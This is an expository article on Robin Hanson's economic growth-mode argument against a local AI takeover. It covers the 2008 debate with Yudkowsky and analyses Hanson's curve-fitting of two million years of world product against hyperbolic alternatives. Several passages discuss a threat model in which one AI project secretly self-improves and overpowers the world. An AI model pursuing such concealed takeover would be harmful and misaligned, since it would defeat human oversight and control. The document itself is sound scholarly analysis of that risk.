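# Robin Hanson's growth-mode argument against a local AI takeover

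## The 2008 dispute and the growth terms it relies on

In his growth-mode argument, the economist Robin Hanson uses economic history to dispute the idea that one artificial intelligence project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world and take it over. He holds that the world economy has grown at a few very different speeds, each fairly steady for a long time, and that machine intelligence might bring on the next, much higher one. He expects the new growth to spread through the whole economy, with some people gaining more than others but no one gaining everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who shared a blog with Hanson in 2008, thought a sudden takeover by a single machine was a serious possibility. He rejected both Hanson's extrapolation and the list of past events it was based on.

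Both men expected machine intelligence to matter enormously, but they disagreed about where the growth would happen. One possibility was that a single AI project could go from negligible to able to take over the world within days or weeks. The other was that machine intelligence would speed up growth everywhere at once, with many firms and countries sharing in it. The first outcome is a local takeover, in which one project or machine grows apart from the rest of the economy until it can overpower everyone else.

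Hanson put the idea in business terms in a post of 12 November 2008, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He imagined a company called UberTool that owns a set of tools, each useful for improving the others. UberTool sells almost nothing, keeps its improvements to itself, and continues improving until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

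The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools partly to help them build better ones. Engelbart had more foresight than almost anyone and gave a famous demonstration in 1968, but he lost most of his funding a few years later without displacing anybody. Hanson argued that this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should succeed when the same plan looks absurd for UberTool. Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting", since Engelbart's tools never rewrote their users' brains.

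Hanson and Yudkowsky described the speed of the imagined takeover differently. On 10 December Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's scenario as an AI growing from unimportant to world-conquering within roughly a week. He guessed that this meant growth of over twenty orders of magnitude, or sixty doublings, which is one doubling every 2.8 hours. (Sixty doublings are about eighteen orders of magnitude.) Yudkowsky answered that twenty orders of magnitude in a week did not sound right, except perhaps at the tail end, after the AI had acquired nanotechnology. The next day he wrote that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years.

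Sixty doublings spread over two years would come about twelve days apart. Hanson forecasts that the entire world economy will double every week to month after the next transition. So at the slow end of Yudkowsky's range, the two men are describing similar speeds, and their remaining disagreement is over whether one project or everybody grows that fast. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

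### From the growth papers to the ebook

Hanson was an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993 and later an associate professor of economics at George Mason University, according to Reason's short biography, *Robin Hanson*. He described his growth idea ten years before the dispute, in a message to a mailing list on 5 June 1998. In that message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) said that economic history looked like a sequence of exponential growth modes, and that within about fifty years the economy might move to a mode with a doubling time between one month and four years.

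He was trying out more than one theory at the time. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), a journal paper of the same month, Hanson derived a slow and a fast mode of growth from the supply and demand of investment capital, and the abstract includes no sequence of historical eras. In September, Hanson (1998) finished the first version of his historical model, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised for more than two years. Announcing one revision in March 2000, in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) said he was basically predicting a "singularity" in the next century. He was more guarded in the abstract of the December version of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000), where he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode might appear within a century.

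In June 2008, Hanson brought the argument to a wider audience with *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article in IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the main professional body of electrical engineers. That month he also wrote about takeover on Overcoming Bias, the blog he shared with Yudkowsky. On 19 June, in *History of Transition Inequality*, he compared how much the first adopters of each earlier growth mode had gained over everyone else. On 20 June, in *Outside View of Singularity*, he drew the conclusion about AI. Taking an "outside view" means forecasting a case from the record of similar past cases, rather than from the details of the case itself, which would be an inside view.

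Yudkowsky answered on 23 June. He objected that past growth came from optimizers such as natural selection and the human brain, which were hardly changed by what they produced, while a self-improving AI would change itself. Hanson replied the same day. One of his complaints was that Yudkowsky had discussed growth rates but not yet transition inequality, meaning how much more the first adopters of a new mode gain than everyone else. The complaint was fair, because predicting very fast growth does not establish who gets it.

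The main exchange began on 12 November 2008 with UberTool and ran to the middle of December, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. In June 2011 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than first movers did in the farming and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. Hanson reported in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011) that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. He thought the result reflected little on him, because contrarians usually win such debates.

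The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, published the posts as an ebook in 2013, together with a transcript of the live debate and a new technical report by Yudkowsky. LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* also lists a further post by Hanson in 2014 and a 2017 exchange over AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go.

### The odds, and what the two men agreed on

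Hanson's post "Setting the Stage", published on 18 November 2008, shows most clearly how much he and Yudkowsky disagreed. He wrote that they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

The dispute is about a surprise takeover of the world by a single AI system that programmers wrote directly. A machine that came to dominate the world over several decades would not count, and neither would a takeover by emulations, which are computer models of particular scanned human brains, detailed enough to behave as those brains would. Hanson thought emulations were more likely than hand-coded AI to arrive first, and Yudkowsky thought the reverse, though Hanson called this a modest disagreement.

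Hanson thought the two sides agreed on much else. By his account, both believed that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and that it was already well worth thinking about. Both thought it would more likely than not appear within a century, though progress up to 2008 did not strongly suggest the next few decades. They considered hand-coding and emulation feasible routes, and thought somebody should be working on how to make machine intelligences "friendly". They also agreed that many people said silly things about the subject, and that it was better to ignore them than to believe the opposite of whatever they said.

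Hanson and Yudkowsky also agreed on two points about method, which limited what either could claim later. The first is that mathematics and deep insights can be powerful compared with trend fitting and crude analogies. This is a large concession from Hanson, whose case starts with a fitted trend. The second is that long-term historical trends are suggestive of future events, "but not strongly so". When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if his series of exponentials simply stopped, Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as it had.

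If the pattern has up to an even chance of breaking, it cannot by itself put the probability of a takeover "below 1%". Hanson also needs the claim that even if the pattern broke, it would very rarely break in this particular way. In "Setting the Stage" he attributed the extra confidence to concepts from the economic study of growth and innovation, on which he relied most heavily. Many researchers had tested these concepts on many cases, he said, and they made a single suddenly superpowerful AI look unlikely. He complained that Yudkowsky had worked out his concepts for himself and that few others had adopted them. Yudkowsky credited the notion of an intelligence explosion, in which a smart mind makes itself smarter, to the mathematician I. J. Good, and said numerous AI researchers believed something like it.

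### World product, doubling times and two kinds of growth

World product is the value of everything the world produces in a year. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson put it at about $50 trillion in 2008. Nobody kept such accounts in early periods, so for those he used estimates that the economic historian Brad DeLong had made from population figures. For most of history, nearly everyone lived close to subsistence and output per person barely changed, so twice as many people meant roughly twice the product. Hanson therefore measured world product by the number of people it could support at a subsistence income. As a result, the growth curve is really a population curve for most of the two million years in question, and any error in the population estimates becomes an error in the curve.

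A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage every year. The time it takes to double, called its doubling time, then stays the same however large it gets. An economy of size 100 with a 15-year doubling time reaches 200 after 15 years, 400 after 30 and 800 after 45. A doubling time of T years corresponds to a yearly growth rate of 2^(1/T) − 1. A doubling time of 15 years, about what Hanson gives for the industrial economy, is therefore 4.7% growth a year. His figure for the farming economy, 900 years, is 0.08% a year.

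Over a seventy-year lifetime, an economy that doubles every 15 years grows about 25-fold, while one that doubles every 900 years grows by between 5 and 6%. A farmer could easily have mistaken the slower growth for a run of decent harvests. Doublings also compound faster than intuition suggests. Ten doublings multiply an economy by about a thousand, and twenty by about a million.

Hanson uses "growth mode" to mean a long period in which world product grows at a roughly constant exponential rate. A transition is the change from one mode to a much faster one. The doubling time drops, and growth then settles at a new, finite rate. Hanson also calls a transition a "singularity", which can mislead because other writers use that word for the arrival of superhuman machines or for growth that becomes infinite.

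Growth that does run to infinity is hyperbolic. Here the growth rate itself rises with the size of the economy. Suppose it rises in direct proportion, so that an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. Writing Y for its size and a for a constant, the equation is dY/dt = aY², and its solution is Y = 1/(a(t* − t)), which has no finite value at the date t*. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 16 years, the next take 8, 4, 2 and 1, and infinitely many doublings fit into 32 years. An exponential economy that starts from the same size and also needs 16 years for its first doubling does nothing of the kind:

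| Year | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 28 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 30 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 31 | 3.8 | 32 |
| 32 | 4 | infinite |

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to human population data, and the curve reached infinity in the early twenty-first century. Hanson cited their paper as a famous warning against taking a model too literally. The hyperbola that best fits his own data on world product reaches infinity in 2004.

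Whether history is a handful of separate growth modes or one smooth hyperbola affects the takeover question as well as the arithmetic. With separate modes, one can look at each transition, see who started it and ask how well they did. That record of first movers loses much of its meaning if growth followed a smooth hyperbola, because there are then no distinct transitions to compare.

### The argument in five steps

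The following summary of Hanson's case combines the 2008 article and the June blog posts, because he did not set it out as a numbered list.

1. World product has grown in a few long modes, each at a roughly constant rate, with rare and fairly quick transitions between them. Hanson counts hunting, farming and industry, and more tentatively an earlier era in which animal brains grew.

2. Another transition is likely. From the spacing of the earlier ones, Hanson judged in *Outside View of Singularity* that the next was perhaps overdue already and would be substantially overdue in a century.

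3. Machine intelligence could cause it. A very large speedup cannot come from improving one small sector, because the rest of the economy would hold it back. Human labour goes into everything, and about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a cheap substitute for labour could have the necessary reach.

4. The advantage of early adopters has shrunk with each transition. In *History of Transition Inequality* Hanson traced it from the near-total replacement of rival lineages among early humans to much smaller gains for the first farmers and the first industrial countries. He attributed the decline mainly to better sharing of information and to economies that depend on one another over larger areas. This step carries the conclusion about takeover, since the first three could all be true in a world where a single machine did all the growing.

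5. The next transition should therefore bring only a moderate amount of inequality, and a local takeover by one AI is unlikely.

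## How Hanson modelled economic history as a series of exponential modes

Hanson's claim that world product has grown in a few long modes comes from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a working paper in which he fitted curves to estimates spanning two million years. Economists already used exponential growth to describe separate stretches of the past, such as the world economy of the last half century or the spread of humans before agriculture. Several had modelled the industrial revolution as a change from one exponential rate to another. Hanson thought it natural to join these stretches into a single formal model, and he knew of nobody who had. Twenty years later, the economist David Roodman reviewed the field in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) and put Hanson's model in its own category. Roodman also wrote an essay on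 this research for Coefficient Giving, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, in which he credits Hanson with being the first to study economic output, and not just population, over so long a span.

The parameter values here come from the paper's web version of 3 May 2000. Hanson describes the same two models and names the same three modes in the abstract of the December 2000 version.

### Turning head counts into world product

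Most of Hanson's data came from Brad De Long. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), De Long calculated world product by multiplying population by income per head. He took population from the economist Michael Kremer, and income since 1820 from Angus Maddison's estimates in 1990 dollars. Nobody had income figures for earlier years, so De Long inferred them from population growth. Between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of yearly world population growth went with about $1,165 more income per head, and De Long assumed that the same linear relationship held before 1820. Under that assumption, a population growing by 0.1% a year is only about $117 a head richer than one that is not growing at all, so his estimated incomes barely change for thousands of years.

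The reasoning is Malthusian. If better seeds or tools raised output, more children survived, and the additional people used up the gain. When Equitable Growth republished the paper in 2014, De Long added that economies had worked this way for 95% of the time since the invention of agriculture. In his preferred series, population grows 106-fold between 10,000 BC and AD 1500, from 4 million to 425 million, while income per head rises by only about half.

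De Long made one more adjustment. He judged that about three quarters of modern spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so he "somewhat arbitrarily" added a further fourfold rise in output per head since then. With this adjustment, world product grows 234-fold between 1800 and 2000, doubling every 25 years on average. Without it, world product grows 59-fold, doubling every 34 years. Hanson used the adjusted series. The programmer Hal Finney (2000), commenting on a March 2000 draft in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, was "alarmed" to learn of the factor because product quality is so subjective.

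For dates before 10,000 BC, De Long relied on three population estimates that Edward Deevey had published in 1960. Hanson replaced these with two newer ones. John Hawks and colleagues had inferred from genetic evidence that the population was about 10,000 at around 2 million BC. They also accepted Kenneth Weiss's estimate of about half a million people at some point between 1 million and 500,000 BC, which Hanson entered at 750,000 BC. His series has 54 data points, and these two cover more than 99% of the period.

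Those two points, together with the 4 million people of 10,000 BC, roughly determine the growth rate of the hunting mode. Going from 10,000 people to 4 million takes 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years over 1.99 million years. At that rate, the population would have passed 430,000 in 750,000 BC, which is close to Weiss's figure. This match is weak evidence that growth was steady. Hawks and colleagues claimed only that they could not reject exponential growth, and when Hanson repeated the calculation for IEEE Spectrum in 2008, he made it conditional on fairly steady growth. The end point is also uncertain. The BioNumbers database entry *Human Population Size at onset of Neolithic 10000 years before present*, which cites Hawks's paper, gives 1 million people for the dawn of farming. That would lengthen the doubling time to about 300,000 years.

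Replacing Deevey's estimates also changed the number of modes. In the March draft, whose results Finney's message quotes, Hanson's preferred model had two modes before farming, with doubling times of 1,367,000 and 130,000 years. By 12 April Hanson (2000) had announced, in a message under the same title, a substantial revision that used the newer population estimates and had a single hunting mode. The farming and industrial figures hardly changed. The number of modes before farming therefore depended on which two or three prehistoric estimates Hanson trusted.

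The later population figures are firmer than the earlier ones, but still rough. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six long-run datasets and describes the method behind all of them as "educated guess-work". De Long found that the authorities mostly agreed, but warned that this did not make them right. The exception was an estimate for around 5000 BC that was eight times everyone else's. Farming takes over in Hanson's model at almost exactly that time. If the population in 5000 BC were 40 million instead of 5 million, the average doubling time up to AD 1500 would be about 1,900 years instead of about 1,000.

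### A sum of four exponentials

Hanson first tried the simplest way of putting growth modes together, which is to add them up:

W(t) = A₁·2^(t/T₁) + A₂·2^(t/T₂) + A₃·2^(t/T₃) + A₄·2^(t/T₄)

Here W is world product and t is time in years. Each mode has a level A and a doubling time T, so the model has eight free parameters. Hanson chose them to minimize the squared differences between the logarithms of the model's values and of the data. Using logarithms weights a 10% miss in 5000 BC the same as a 10% miss in 1990, although the later miss is much larger in absolute terms.

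| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest term | Times faster than the mode before | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains (not fitted) | 34 million years | 550 million BC | | about 16 |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 148 | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 267 | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 15 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4 | over 6.3 |

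The speedups in the table are ratios of doubling times. Hanson's own table lists their base-2 logarithms instead, under the heading "Doubles of DT", so farming's speedup appears there as 8.1.

The row for animal brains comes from fossils and was not used in the fit. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain volume divided by the 2/3 power of body volume doubled about every 50 million. Maximum brain size therefore grew by 1/50 + (2/3)/70 doublings per million years, or one doubling every 34 million years. Hanson admitted that this is not obviously growth in world product. He included it because a human-like economy had to wait for a land animal with hands and a large enough brain, so brain growth seemed to be the relevant mode before hunting.

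Hanson marked the mode with a 58-year doubling time with two question marks because he could not match it to any known era. He thought it appeared only because a plain sum of exponentials makes transitions too quick. In such a sum, a new mode that grows far faster than the old one goes from a tenth of the total to nine tenths in a little over six of its own doublings. A direct transition from farming to an industrial mode that doubles every 15 years would therefore take less than a century. The real acceleration lasted much longer, so the fit needed an intermediate term to spread it out. Hanson reported that the fit was visibly much worse without this term.

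### Letting one mode replace or assist another

Hanson's second model lets the speed of each transition vary. It joins two modes of size x and y with a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, combination:

C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The power a controls how the two modes interact. At a = 1 the formula is ordinary addition, so two modes of size 100 make an economy of 200. At a = 2.4 they make only 133, because each reduces what the other adds. As a becomes very large, the total approaches the size of the larger mode, which here is 100. When a is below 1, the economy is larger than the sum of its modes. At a = 0.094, two modes of 100 make about 160,000.

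With three modes, Hanson applied the formula twice. He combined hunting with farming using one power, then combined the result with industry using another.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest term | Times faster than the mode before | Doublings of world product | Power joining it to the earlier modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 (than brains) | 8.9 | |
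| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 | over 9.2 | 0.094 |

This model also has eight free numbers (three levels, three doubling times and two powers). It fits slightly better than the sum, and Hanson preferred it. It has no mysterious 58-year mode, and each of its modes is well over a hundred times faster than the one before. That regularity is much of the model's appeal, and it matters for Hanson's forecasts.

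The reason a high power makes a sharp transition is easiest to see in the growth rate. If the modes grow at rates g_x and g_y, the combined economy grows at

g = (x^a·g_x + y^a·g_y) / (x^a + y^a)

This is an average of the two rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. With a power of 2.4, the new mode gets 0.4% of the weight when it is a tenth the size of the old one and 99.6% when it is ten times the size, so the economy switches almost completely from one rate to the other in between. With a power of 0.094, the new mode's weight rises only from 45% to 55% over the same range. Raising the sizes to such a small power nearly erases the difference between them, so the growth rate changes gradually.

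Hanson mistakenly wrote that when a = 0 the formula becomes x times y, so that the two growth rates add. The printed formula is undefined at a = 0 because it would require dividing by zero. As a approaches zero, it behaves like 2^(1/a) multiplied by the square root of xy. The square root halves the sum of the growth rates, so the economy grows at their average, which matches the weighted-average formula with equal weights. Hanson was right that the transition becomes infinitely slow in this limit, because the average stays the same whatever the sizes of x and y. If the rates added, a farming and industrial economy would double about every 6.3 years at every date, including 1700.

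### The industrial transition, worked through

The published parameters give the modelled economy's growth rate at any date. By 1700 the hunting mode is too small to matter, which leaves only farming, industry and the power of 0.094 in the calculation. The farming and industry terms are equal in 2020. Industry completes 1/6.3 = 0.1587 doublings a year and farming 1/909 = 0.0011, so industry gains 0.1576 doublings on farming every year.

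In 1900, 120 years before the crossing, industry is therefore 18.9 doublings behind, or roughly one 500,000th of the size of farming. Raising that fraction to the power 0.094 gives 0.29. Industry's weight in the average is then 0.29/1.29, or about 23%, and farming has the other 77%. The combined economy grows by 0.23 × 0.1587 + 0.77 × 0.0011, or about 0.037 doublings a year, which is a doubling time of 27 years. The same steps for other dates give:

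| Year | Size of the industrial term relative to farming | Weight of industry in the growth rate | Doubling time of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 1 in 1.5 quadrillion | 4% | 147 years |
| 1800 | 1 in 28 billion | 9% | 62 years |
| 1900 | 1 in 500,000 | 23% | 27 years |
| 2000 | 1 in 9 | 45% | 14 years |
| 2020 | equal | 50% | 12.5 years |

The result for 1750 is 96 years, and Hanson mentions in passing that world product was then doubling about once a century.

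The table also explains why Hanson sometimes says the industrial economy doubles every 15 years and sometimes every six. The world economy was doubling roughly every 15 years at the end of the twentieth century. Six years is the doubling time of the pure industrial mode, which the economy is still approaching. Hanson gives both rates in his 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, where he puts present growth at about sixty times the farming rate and eventual growth at about 150 times. In the model the approach is very slow. The doubling time is still 9 years in 2100 and a little over 7 in 2200, assuming no new mode begins first.

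Hanson calls the farming transition sharp and the industrial one gradual, which makes sense if their lengths are measured in doublings of the new mode. In the farming transition, the new mode's weight takes about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90%, which is fewer than three farming doublings. The same rise takes only about 430 years in the industrial transition, but that is nearly seventy industrial doublings.

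Hanson's table lists more than nine doublings of world product for industry, although industry's period of dominance was not due to begin until 2020. Finney asked how this was possible. Hanson had counted the doublings by comparing world product with what the earlier modes would have produced by themselves. With the printed parameters, the combined economy in 2000 is about 565 times as large as farming alone, or 9.1 doublings, which matches the published 9.2 allowing for rounding.

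That factor of 565 is awkward because the industrial term in 2000 is still only a ninth the size of the farming term. Nearly all of the modelled world product comes from how the formula combines the two terms, rather than from their sum. In 2020 the modelled product is about 1,600 times either term, and the industrial term for 1800 is too small to have fed one person. The terms therefore cannot represent the output of actual farms and factories, and "2020" is best read as the year when the two modes contribute equally to the growth rate.

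### What Hanson took the modes to be

Hanson argued that if three or four exponentials can describe history, only a handful of its thousands of large changes were fundamental. The rest either made little difference or were bound to happen in some form at about the time they did. He pointed out that many things grow much faster than the economy around them for a while, but almost always slow down because the size of the total economy limits them. Only very rarely does a fast process change the economy so much that everything else speeds up to match it. Hanson later uses the same idea in his argument about machine intelligence, when he says that improving one small sector cannot speed up the whole economy.

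Hanson found the first transition, from hunting to farming, easy to interpret. The two competed for land and labour, so it made sense that farming mostly replaced hunting and that the fitted power was well above 1. The dates also seemed right. Populations living on domesticated plants and animals appear to have grown exponentially for several thousand years before farming became dominant around 5000 BC, which is consistent with a small new economy growing alongside a large old one.

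For the industrial transition, Hanson proposed that the two modes helped each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology was often used in farming. But he saw that he could not take the modes' names literally. Finney had asked whether agriculture was still bigger than industry when only a tiny share of Americans worked on farms. In the May version, Hanson answered that much of the non-farming economy must also belong to the "old" mode. This preserves the model but leaves it unclear what the old mode consists of.

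The fitted power is also weaker evidence for complementarity than it looks. It measures how long the change took compared with a 6.3-year doubling time, so anything that stretched out the change would lower it. Differences in timing between countries could have done this, since Britain industrialized well before Japan, and Japan well before China. Even if every country had switched sharply, the world total would have accelerated gradually, and fitting a single curve to that total cannot distinguish this effect from complementarity.

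Since "industry" did not quite describe the new mode, Hanson looked for a better description. If the new mode existed in small quantities long before it dominated, some activities should already have been doubling every 6 to 15 years while the rest of the world grew much more slowly. His best candidates came from the historian of science Derek de Solla Price. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750. The number of American engineers doubled every 10 years and the number of important discoveries every 20.

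From this Hanson suggested, "though only weakly", that the root of modern growth might be a new way of spreading knowledge. Farming societies had spread seeds and artifacts through networks of fairly unspecialized people. In the new mode, specialists who can explain their work pass it on to others in the same subject, wherever they live. The idea fits his later view that good tools depend on insights from a large community, but his data give it little support. None of the measures he lists doubles as fast as every 6.3 years, the rate in the model he preferred, so he had to suppose that some broader measure of "scientific"-like activity would double that fast. His target range of 6 to 15 years was also wide enough that a few measures were likely to match even if the idea were wrong.

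Hanson also had to explain why, if an economy could grow so fast, it had not done so earlier. His simplest answer was that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In a variant, people in a bigger economy make more attempts to find a new mode, so a discovery becomes likely at around a certain size. He saw some support in a graph of growth rates against world product, which looks roughly like a staircase. The growth rate stays near one level while the economy expands by a factor of a few hundred, then climbs to the next.

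The equations contain no such threshold. Roodman points out that, taken literally, they imply that the forces behind every later revolution were already present in our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. On this reading, the modes became noticeable at different times because they started at different levels and grew at different speeds. But until some 18,000 years before farming became dominant, the farming term in the sum of exponentials is less than the output of one person, which is meaningless. The fit would be just as good if farming had not existed then, so the data cannot be used to choose between Hanson's threshold and Roodman's literal reading. Hanson's comparison of first movers still needs something like the threshold, because it assumes that each mode began in a particular place with particular people, which the curve-fitting does not establish.

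## How well the mode model fits the data

Hanson reported an average error of 1.8% for his sum of four exponentials and 1.7% for the CES combination of three modes. The best-fitting hyperbola, which goes to infinity in 2004, had an average error of 10% on the same data. The modes clearly fit better, but Hanson did not define these percentages, so readers have to work out what they measure.

The percentage errors are probably errors in the logarithm of world product, since Hanson fitted his curves to logarithms. They are hard to read as errors in world product itself. With the published parameters, the CES curve grows about 134-fold between 10,000 BC and AD 1500, while De Long's population and income figures imply roughly 160-fold growth. Over the twentieth century, the curve grows 40-fold and the data 37-fold. If the errors are in the logarithm, then when the world economy could support 100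 million people, a 1.7% error meant missing world product by a factor of nearly 1.4, and a 10% error by a factor of more than six. The mode model would still be a good description of an economy that grew by a factor of tens of millions, but it would not be accurate to within 2%.

The mode models also have eight free parameters each, while a hyperbola has two, or three if its steepness can vary. Extra parameters always improve a fit. If the errors at the 54 data points were independent, five or six more parameters would reduce the typical error by about 6%, far less than the difference Hanson found. But the errors are not independent. Hanson attributed most of them to fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so the curve stays too high or too low for centuries at a time. Neighbouring data points therefore repeat much of the same information, and the percentages overstate the evidence for the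 modes. Hanson's two mode models differ only slightly in fit. The CES combination has an 8.5% smaller total squared error with the same number of parameters.

Hanson also refit both models to data that stopped in 1900, to see how well they would have predicted the next hundred years. The sum of exponentials implied that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, compared with the actual 37-fold. The CES model, which he preferred, implied only 22-fold. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time was almost unchanged, at 6.4 years instead of 6.3, but its date for industry overtaking farming moved to about 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that the model's timing is less reliable than its growth rates. He already knew the twentieth-century data when he chose both formulas, so even the sum of exponentials' good result is not quite a forecast.

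### Growth since 2000

The years after 2000 are a fairer test, since nobody could have adjusted the model to fit them. Hanson's CES parameters imply that the world economy should have grown by 5.1% a year in 2000, 5.7% in 2019 and 5.8% in 2025. Roodman found that world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7% a year.

Part of the gap comes from De Long's fourfold adjustment for new kinds of goods, which ordinary growth statistics do not include. Spread evenly over the two centuries after 1800, the adjustment adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. The table shows the comparison with and without it.

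| | Growth of world product, 2000 to 2019 | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| CES model | 2.7-fold | 5.4% |
| CES model without the adjustment | 2.4-fold | 4.7% |
| Doubling every 15 years | 2.4-fold | 4.7% |
| Doubling every 15 years, without the adjustment | 2.1-fold | 4.0% |
| Actual | 2.0-fold | 3.7% |

So the 15-year doubling time that Hanson usually quotes fits the data fairly well, but the CES model does worse. Its overestimate of a fifth to a third is no larger than some of its misses in earlier centuries, and nineteen years is a short test for a model that covers two million. The more serious problem is that, according to the model, growth should have been speeding up. World product would have had to grow by about 11% a year from 2019, or 8% without the adjustment, to return to the model's path by 2025. Actual growth was far slower over that period, which included the pandemic recession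 of 2020.

The 6.3-year doubling time of the pure industrial mode is still an extrapolation, since no year in the record comes close to it. Much of the model's regularity depends on this figure. It makes industry grow 144 times faster than farming, which looks like a repeat of farming's 246-fold speedup over hunting. The 19-year doubling time observed since 2000 would make industry only about 48 times faster than farming.

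Some economists have recently questioned whether modern growth is exponential. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital cannot explain, rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains two points a year, it grows by 2% in the first year but by only 1% a year once it reaches 200. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found strong evidence of the same pattern in the United States. This would mean that productivity in Hanson's industrial mode has no constant growth rate to settle at. The finding does not carry over directly to world product, which also depends on how many workers and machines there are. Philippon's longer series does fit Hanson's division of history into separate periods, since its yearly gains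 get larger only around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

### One accelerating process instead of several modes

The main alternative to Hanson's model is a single process in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) popularized this view with a graph of how long the world economy took to double at each date. For most of history, the points lie close to a straight line that reaches zero in the early twenty-first century. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* plotted De Long's series without the adjustment for new goods and found that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy.

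Von Foerster and his colleagues had explained in 1960 why this might happen. If two populations each grow by 1% a year and have no effect on each other, their total also grows by 1%. Exponential growth is therefore what one would expect from people who never interact. Real people compete for resources, which slows growth, and copy each other's inventions, which speeds it up. The growth rate should then depend on how many people there are:

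dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is population, s sets the overall speed, and B determines how strongly size affects the growth rate. A B of 0 gives exponential growth, and a B of 1 gives the simplest hyperbola. For any B above 0 the solution is

y = (sB(t* − t))^(−1/B)

which becomes infinite at the date t*. Von Foerster's group fitted this curve to two thousand years of population estimates and put t* at Friday 13 November 2026. The curve soon failed. Roodman, in his essay for Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), points out that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has halved since.

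In 1993 Michael Kremer proposed an economic mechanism. Technology determines how many people the world can feed, and population stays close to that limit. More people have more ideas, and because everyone can use the same idea at once, each idea raises the limit for everybody. A population twice as large therefore improves technology twice as fast and grows at twice the percentage rate. Kremer tested whether population grew faster between successive estimates when it started out larger. Using a million years of data up to 1960, just before fertility began falling worldwide, he estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11.

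Roodman applied the same idea to world product and built chance into it. In simplified form, his equation is

growth rate = s·Y^B + δ + random shock

where Y is world product and δ is a constant rate of gain or loss, such as depreciation. Because growth depends on size, a shock affects everything that comes after it. A plague or a lost invention makes the economy smaller, so it grows more slowly and takes off later. Kremer's method left this out by treating each interval's error as if it ended with the interval. When Roodman tried both methods on simulated histories, his own estimates of B had less than half the spread of those from Kremer's method.

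Roodman estimated B at 0.55 using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, so each doubling of world product raises its growth rate by about 46%. Most of the historical figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the fitted model's predictions for them. In half of the model's simulated futures, world product reaches infinity by 2047. Roodman does not expect infinite output, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

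He also argues that acceleration is easier to explain in theory than constant growth. In one of his illustrations for Open Philanthropy, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy can then invest four times as much in the next generation, so each input gains four units instead of one, going from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. Growth stays constant only if something important, usually technology, improves at a fixed rate however rich the economy becomes. Standard textbook models assume this without explaining it. Hanson's equations likewise don't explain why growth should be steady within a mode.

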